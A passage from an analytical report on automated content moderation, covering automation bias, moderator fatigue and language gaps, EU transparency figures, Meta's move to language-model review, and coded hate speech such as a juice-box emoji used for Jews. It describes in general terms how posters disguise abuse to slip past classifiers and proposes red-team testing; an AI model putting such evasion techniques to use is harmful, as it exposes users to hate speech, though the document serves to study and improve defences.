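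The bare prediction's failure to raise accuracy doesn't show automation bias. If participants had copied an accurate prediction, their accuracy would have risen, so many of them must have ignored it or used it badly. An experiment by Chiang and Yin, which Lai and colleagues describe, gives more direct evidence of excessive trust. People relied on a model more when the cases were unlike its training data, although it was less accurate on them. Disguised text is also often unlike the training data, so moderators may rely too much on a classifier when they judge it.

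Ordinary explanations seem to help people only slightly. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants trying to tell AI-written text from human writing were right 50.2% of the time from the text alone and 51% to 55% of the time with five ordinary kinds of explanation. Explanations from a model trained on how people decide raised accuracy to 63.8%. A language model used in place of the participants had reached 76.4% with untrained explanations, so testing explanations on another model can greatly overestimate their value to people. The task wasn't moderation, but it resembles the problem of spotting a machine-altered message.

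The way a model presents its advice may also affect how carefully people think. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) tested supportive, neutral and argumentative feedback on notes people had written about posts. The benefit depended on the type of feedback and on how actively the writers engaged with it. A moderation tool could show moderators the best argument against its own label, though an attacker might try to influence that argument through the post's wording.

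*IT-DT* (2023) explains suspected attacks by using attention weights and gradients to identify the words that probably caused a misclassification. It then suggests replacements intended to restore the right label and involves human experts in checking the results. This could help people notice the kind of altered words that Dyrmishi's participants missed. A tampering detector can also send a post to review even if the post's toxicity score is low, which gives the reworded post in the earlier example another chance of reaching a moderator. But the detector would need a very low false-alarm rate, because wrongly flagging 2% of the posts below the example platform's band would send about 19,500 of them to review and nearly fill the queue.

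### Limits of human review

Moderators don't always agree about what breaks a rule. The trained annotators who labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues agreed only moderately about hate speech, although they agreed more about its extreme forms. An attacker can exploit this disagreement by making a post ambiguous rather than innocent-looking. A majority vote of several moderators can correct individual mistakes, as in an ensemble, but three reviews per post would cut the example platform's capacity from 20,000 posts to about 6,700. Clearer guidelines and training can improve agreement with less review time.

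Fatigue also makes review less reliable. According to *Power Echoes* (2026), heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement, and moderators may focus on some kinds of abuse while becoming less sensitive to others. A flood of borderline posts could therefore cause errors as well as delays.

Hard cases may also need more time than a quota allows. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 US adults chose which of two posts was more likely to break a policy, and reasoning models made the same choices. The study compared people's decision times with the number of tokens the models used, and found that people and models responded similarly to difficulty. If disguised posts take longer to understand, a fixed time per post puts moderators at a disadvantage on the posts that attackers have worked to disguise.

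Expert queues give difficult cases to people with more time or knowledge. Bachar and colleagues propose sending posts with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers, and using cases that the policy doesn't cover to improve the policy. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which language models decide easy cases and give human experts reasons and relevant policy clauses for hard ones. Both arrangements depend on the system identifying hard cases, so they don't help when it makes an error with high confidence.

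Language coverage can matter more than the routing rule. A moderator who doesn't know a language can't recognise its slang or coded insults, and a translation may remove them. In simulations by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent much of the exposure to hate speech in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result, because of both the volume of posts and a weaker detector. In languages with fewer users, harmful posts may stay up even when the writer doesn't disguise them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) links failures to remove harmful posts, including some connected with the Rohingya genocide, to a lack of staff and attention for these languages.

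Reading abuse all day can also harm moderators. Lai and colleagues point to research on the emotional labour of volunteer moderators and argue that automation can help prevent burnout. Rotating moderators between queues limits how long anyone spends on the worst material, though it may also take them away from a form of disguise they have just learned to recognise. Automatically removing obvious abuse spares moderators some of it, but leaves them with posts that are more ambiguous and more often disguised.

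## What moderation on large platforms shows

For years, large platforms have let software decide much of what stays up. According to a July 2026 history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. Platforms relied on automation much more in 2020, when the pandemic suddenly reduced the number of moderators at work, and they have not returned to earlier levels since.

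Until recently, classifiers did most of the automated work and people reviewed what the classifiers couldn't settle. Meta paid outside firms such as Accenture for much of that review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Large language models are now taking over part of that review. TikTok also combines staff with automation, and its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* mentions a pilot of language models.

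### What platforms report under EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to publish how much content they remove and how often their automated systems make mistakes. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms with at least 45 million EU users must report every six months and describe their moderators' qualifications and languages. They must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. The reports have had to follow a common template since July 2025, and the first in that format appeared in February 2026.

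In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. People took part in the other 6 million or so removals. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. Its monthly EU users grew from 135.9 million in October 2023, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, to 189 million in the latest figure. There are now about 51,000 users for each moderator, up from about 22,000 in late 2023.

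The total number of moderators is a poor guide to how many can read each language. Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, reported that TikTok had cut its English, French and German moderators even though its EU total had risen slightly, from 6,287 to 6,354. The company had added people who weren't assigned to any language. It had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish, both official EU languages.

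Published error rates are even harder to compare, because companies divide by different totals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of content on Facebook and Instagram. This is a share of everything people post, hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and almost none of it was ever at risk of removal. A summary of the same data by Particle News says that just over 90% of removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. There were at least 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, together more than half a million a day.

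TikTok publishes yet another set of measures. It claimed 99.1% accuracy for its automated moderation in the second half of 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. Worldwide, it removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

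| Platform and period | Errors or reversals | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, July to September 2025 | under 0.1% | everything posted |
| Facebook, July to September 2025 | just under 10% | removals |
| Instagram, July to September 2025 | just under 13% | removals |
| TikTok in the EU, July to December 2024 | 0.9% | automated moderation |
| TikTok worldwide, October to December 2025 | 4.8% | removed videos |

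The first three rows are consistent with one another. Even if people had posted only 100 billion items that quarter, 52.7 million mistakes would be about 0.05% of them. The TikTok figures cover different places and periods, and reinstatements reflect only the mistakes that somebody noticed. None of the five figures includes harmful posts that the platform left up, which is the error an evader tries to cause.

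Appeals give a partial check on wrongful removals. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions in the EU in two years, according to Commission findings reported in Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. That is a small share of all decisions, since eight social media platforms recorded 630 million in the second half of 2025 alone. A low reversal rate can mean that mistakes are rare or that appealing is difficult. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta didn't let Facebook and Instagram users challenge decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

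The data also contain errors. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first standardised reports from those eight platforms against the public database and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness on every platform. YouTube, for instance, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Earlier studies it reviews found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, but their entries in the database described decisions that were not fully automated. A figure such as TikTok's 94.1% therefore depends partly on what the company counts as human review.

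### Meta's move to language models

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules "over the next few years" and rely less on outside firms. Each system would go into general use only after consistently outperforming existing methods. People would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta considered AI better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic material, and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly change tactics.

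In its announcement, Meta reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta said the systems worked in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages, and that they could adapt to new slang, code words and emoji meanings. If they can adapt in this way, they could address a major weakness of older classifiers. But the announcement included five successes and no failures, and it didn't give absolute error rates or results for individual languages.

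By late June, AI handled half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of the review work for certain content formats by the end of the year. Hutchinson's headline applies the 90% to staff, but a company could automate 90% of its routine reviews and still keep more than 10% of its reviewers, because the remaining cases take longer. The Financial Times also reported expected savings of billions a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, but Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited better quality.

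Meta was also cutting staff. Guardian Liberty Voice's *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (2026) reports 8,000 layoffs and 7,000 transfers to AI work. Those numbers cover every department and leave out moderators who worked for other firms, so they don't measure how many people stopped moderating.

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who said that the change had gone badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts their descriptions of "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact some teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. The employees said that the AI systems often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rules. Affected users then had more trouble getting the mistake corrected,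 even if they knew someone at the company.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, when acting against content that broke its rules, and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal, and denied that it enforces its rules according to political affiliation.

Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta's figures are averages. In an invented example, human reviewers make 10 mistakes per 100 decisions in every language, and 90% of decisions concern posts in English. If a new system makes 8 mistakes per 100 in English and 15 per 100 in other languages, its overall rate is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 15, or 8.7 per 100. That is 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers made, even though the rate outside English is 50% higher. Only results for each language could rule out such a pattern.

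The employees' accounts don't show how common the errors are either, because people who talk to a newspaper about their employer are not a representative sample, and they see the cases that go wrong. But they are well placed to know whether a team still exists, and Meta's reply, as Harrison Dupré quotes it, doesn't mention staffing. The reply also doesn't specify who the human reviewers in the test were, how much time they had, or whether any of the posts had been written to get past a filter. The Decoder attributes the same two percentages to tests since March, so the figures may partly predate the conditions that employees described in November.

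### How people evade moderation in practice

Some people try to evade moderation on live platforms with altered spellings like those in *Perturbations in the Wild*. But many give ordinary, correctly spelled words a private meaning. New America, a US think tank, describes white supremacists who used company names such as "Google" and "Yahoo" in place of ethnic slurs.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, gives a more recent example in a comment it submitted to Meta's Oversight Board in October. Some Instagram users use a juice-box emoji to refer to Jews, because "juice" and "Jews" sound alike. In one post, the emoji and the words "6 million" appeared over an AI-generated video that celebrated the Holocaust. CyberWell also describes writers who add a joke or a disclaimer to make a hateful message look harmless.

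Such codes defeat several of the defences tested in experiments. A spell checker finds nothing to correct, and training on synonyms doesn't help, because "Google" isn't a synonym for a slur until a group starts using it as one. Banning the term would be worse, because if one in 10,000 posts with a juice-box emoji is hateful, banning the emoji would remove 9,999 harmless posts for each hateful one. The classifier has to combine clues from the words, the image and perhaps the writer's earlier posts, each of which may look harmless alone.

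Language models should be better at this than older classifiers because they can use more context, but it is unclear how much better they are on Meta's platforms. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, a response to the March announcement, four leaders of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) wrote that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. CyberWell's examples show that people use these disguises, but because CyberWell looks for hateful posts, its examples can't show what share of them a platform catches.

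Before a platform can respond to a new coded expression, someone has to notice what it means, staff have to decide whether it breaks a rule, and developers have to update the system. A conventional classifier needs new labelled examples and retraining. With a language model, developers may only need to change the written instructions, which could take much less time, though they would still have to check for new false alarms. Meta says its systems adapt to rapidly changing language, but its announcement gives no figure for how long this takes.

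The EU's database can't supply that figure. It records the grounds for each decision but not the post itself, so researchers can't search it for a new code word. The records also arrive late. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the second half of 2025, the median delay between a decision and its appearance in the database was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. The moderation itself may have been much quicker.

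Meta's figures on scams leave out the advertisements it failed to catch. The company says it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Because that percentage covers only the advertisements Meta removed, it would still be 92% if scammers had disguised another 50 million so well that neither the software nor users noticed them. Zuckerberg's 99% figure from 2018 had the same limitation.

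Prevalence is a better measure. Meta takes a sample of what people see, has it labelled, and estimates how much of it breaks the rules, so a post that got past the filter can still be counted if the labeller recognises the violation. At the end of 2025, estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow. If changes in labelling can raise an estimate for nudity by about half, estimates for coded hate speech are probably less reliable.

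Meta has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence. That could allow larger samples, but the measuring model may share the moderating model's mistakes, as members of an ensemble often do. If neither model recognises a code word, the moderating model might let a harmful post through and the measuring model might label it harmless when it turns up in the sample.

### Which decisions should stay with people

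EFF accepts that automation can handle more posts than people could and can spare moderators some disturbing material, but it objects to replacing moderators with automation. In July 2026 it published eight recommendations, including regular audits for bias, public information about when companies use automation, and human decisions on all appeals. It also asked lawmakers not to require automated moderation, whether openly or in effect.

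EFF's concern about languages rests partly on documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta. They showed that algorithms meant to detect terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This was an older system, so the figure is not direct evidence about language models. But EFF also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found errors and inconsistencies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke them. Poor labels would affect both the training and the testing of a new model.

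Meta's plan also keeps people involved in appeals, but the example it gives, appeals against disabled accounts, is narrower than EFF's demand. The cost of meeting that demand depends on how many users appeal. The mistakes and precision rates for the third quarter of 2025 imply roughly 490 million removals on Facebook and Instagram. If users appealed a tenth of them and each appeal took two minutes, the work would require about 3,300 full-time reviewers. That would be expensive, but a company that expects to save billions a year on moderation might accept it.

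The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, takes a position between the two. Its leaders welcomed Meta's plan in March because it could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and improve moderation in neglected languages. They also asked Meta to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They believe moderation needs independent oversight whether people or machines carry it out.

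On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into the use of language models in moderation across the industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks for evidence on how these models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, how systems should pass cases to people, and how outsiders could test and audit the systems. The Board will also draw on early access to Meta's system, so its forthcoming report could be a valuable check on Meta's claims. However, the access is confidential, and the Board may not be able to publish detailed results.

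*Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human* (Gilbert, 2026) describes the volunteer moderators of AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history. They remove every answer that isn't thorough, because a quick reply would otherwise collect votes while an expert was still writing. AI lets anyone produce a long, plausible answer in seconds, so the moderators now also have to judge whether a person wrote it.

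They sometimes get this wrong and ban real people. Other users make false accusations too. Those falsely accused are often people learning English or people with disabilities, and some leave the community. Participants in an experiment described earlier could hardly tell AI-written text from human writing without help, so these mistakes are unsurprising. Gilbert argues that volunteers contribute to the profits of commercial platforms but are overworked and get too little support. The essay gives one moderator's view, but it illustrates that adding people to a system doesn't remove false positives, especially when they have little time and no reliable way to check their suspicions.

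### Disclosures that would help

Current figures can't isolate the effect of AI moderation, because companies changed several things at once. In January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, and it has since changed its reviewer training, introduced language models and begun using fewer outside moderators. Allowing more speech can reduce mistaken removals without making any decision more accurate. If 10% of a platform's 100 million removals are wrong, it has made 10 million mistakes. Halving the removals at the same error rate halves the mistakes but may also leave more harmful posts up.

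Error rates on a random sample of all posts, including those the platform left up, would be much more informative. Suppose reviewers who don't know the system's decisions examine 10,000 random posts in one language and find 40 harmful ones, of which the system had missed 10. The estimated miss rate is 25%, but with so few harmful posts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. A platform would need to take larger samples, or to sample posts with higher scores more heavily and correct for that in the estimate. It would also have to repeat the exercise for each major language.

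A random sample would contain few skilfully disguised posts, so platforms should also test altered ones. They could take 1,000 posts that the system had correctly removed, ask fluent speakers to reword them without changing their meaning, and run the results through the whole process. If the software removed 600 and sent 150 to moderators who recognised them all, 250 would get through. Testing harmless posts with similar alterations would show whether the system was simply removing anything unusual. The testers would need new disguises each time, because developers could train the system on the old ones.

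Companies could publish the rates from such tests but keep the disguised wording private, since they may reasonably worry that it would teach people how to evade moderation. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits at least once a year and lets approved researchers apply for internal data, so outsiders could check the tests without making the wording public.

Platforms could also report how long they took to act on a new code word after it first appeared, and how many moderators they had in each language before and after introducing a new system. They would get the clearest evidence of the system's effect by introducing it in some languages several months before others, while keeping staffing and rules unchanged.
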